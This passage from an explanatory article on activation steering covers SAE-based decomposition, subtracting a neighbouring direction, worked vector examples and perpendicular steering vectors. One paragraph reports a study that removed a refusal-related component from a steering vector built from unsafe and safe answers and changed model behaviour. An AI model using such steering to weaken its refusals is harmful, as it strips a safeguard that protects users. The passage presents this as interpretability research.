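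The SAE accounts for only part of the improvement. Discarding poor directions also raised the scores when the team started from randomly chosen differences. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors, produced medical parts that scored higher than the SAE's in three of four settings. The method also needs thousands of example texts and many calls to judge models. It doesn't recover every concept in the data, and a different starting point can give a different division. Purer parts should cause fewer unwanted changes, but the scores measure consistency, so a part that always brought up the same unwanted concept would still score well.

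### Subtracting a neighbour's direction

If the experimenter knows which concept to avoid, a simpler remedy is the subtraction suggested earlier as a test for overlap. For directions of length one, it gives

d′ = dᵢ − (dᵢ · dⱼ) dⱼ

For example, a target direction (1, 0) and a neighbour (0.3, 0.954) have a cosine of 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 times the neighbour from the target gives (0.91, −0.286).

| At strength 10 | Original direction | Neighbour removed |
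|---|---|---|
| Reading along the target | 10 | 9.1 |
| Reading along the neighbour | 3 | 0 |
| Length of the added vector | 10 | 9.5 |

After removing one moderately close neighbour, the experimenter only has to lengthen the added vector from 10 to 10.5 to bring the target's reading back up to 10.

Removing a very close neighbour requires a much longer steering vector. With a cosine of 0.9, as between the landmark features in the San Francisco example, the same reading would need a vector of length 22.9. The direction would also have a different meaning. Each landmark feature consisted of three parts "San Francisco" to one part its own place. Removing the Alcatraz feature from the bridge feature leaves 0.3 parts San Francisco, one part bridge and −0.9 parts Alcatraz. The new direction has lost most of its San Francisco component, and it pushes against what is specific to Alcatraz almost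 as strongly as it pushes towards the bridge.

Hiramatsu and colleagues tested this subtraction on a vector made from unsafe and safe answers. One part of the vector represented refusing requests and worked against the rest. Removing that part clearly changed the models' behaviour when the team steered at a middle layer, but had little or no effect at a later one. Subtraction can therefore remove something the model uses. However, the team measured only the behaviour they were trying to change, so the test doesn't show whether subtraction protects a neighbouring concept.

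Making steering vectors perpendicular may not prevent side effects. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim on personality traits, in which perpendicular steering vectors still interfered with each other. The made-up directions for thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty show one way this can happen. Removing the thoroughness vector from the disclosure vector (0.3, 0.95) leaves (0, 0.95), which is perpendicular to the thoroughness vector. But steering with this new vector lowers the reading for thoroughness by 0.57 instead of 0.33, so the side effect is worse.

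In that example, the experimenter should have removed the direction that detects thoroughness, which would have left the thoroughness reading unchanged and kept 89 per cent of the intended effect. In a real model, the forecast by Ong and colleagues gives an estimate of the direction to remove. Since (W vᵢ) · rⱼ equals vᵢ · (Wᵀrⱼ), subtracting the component of vᵢ along Wᵀrⱼ would make the predicted side effect zero. But the correlations between forecast and measurement are 0.35 to 0.39, so much of the actual side effect would probably remain.
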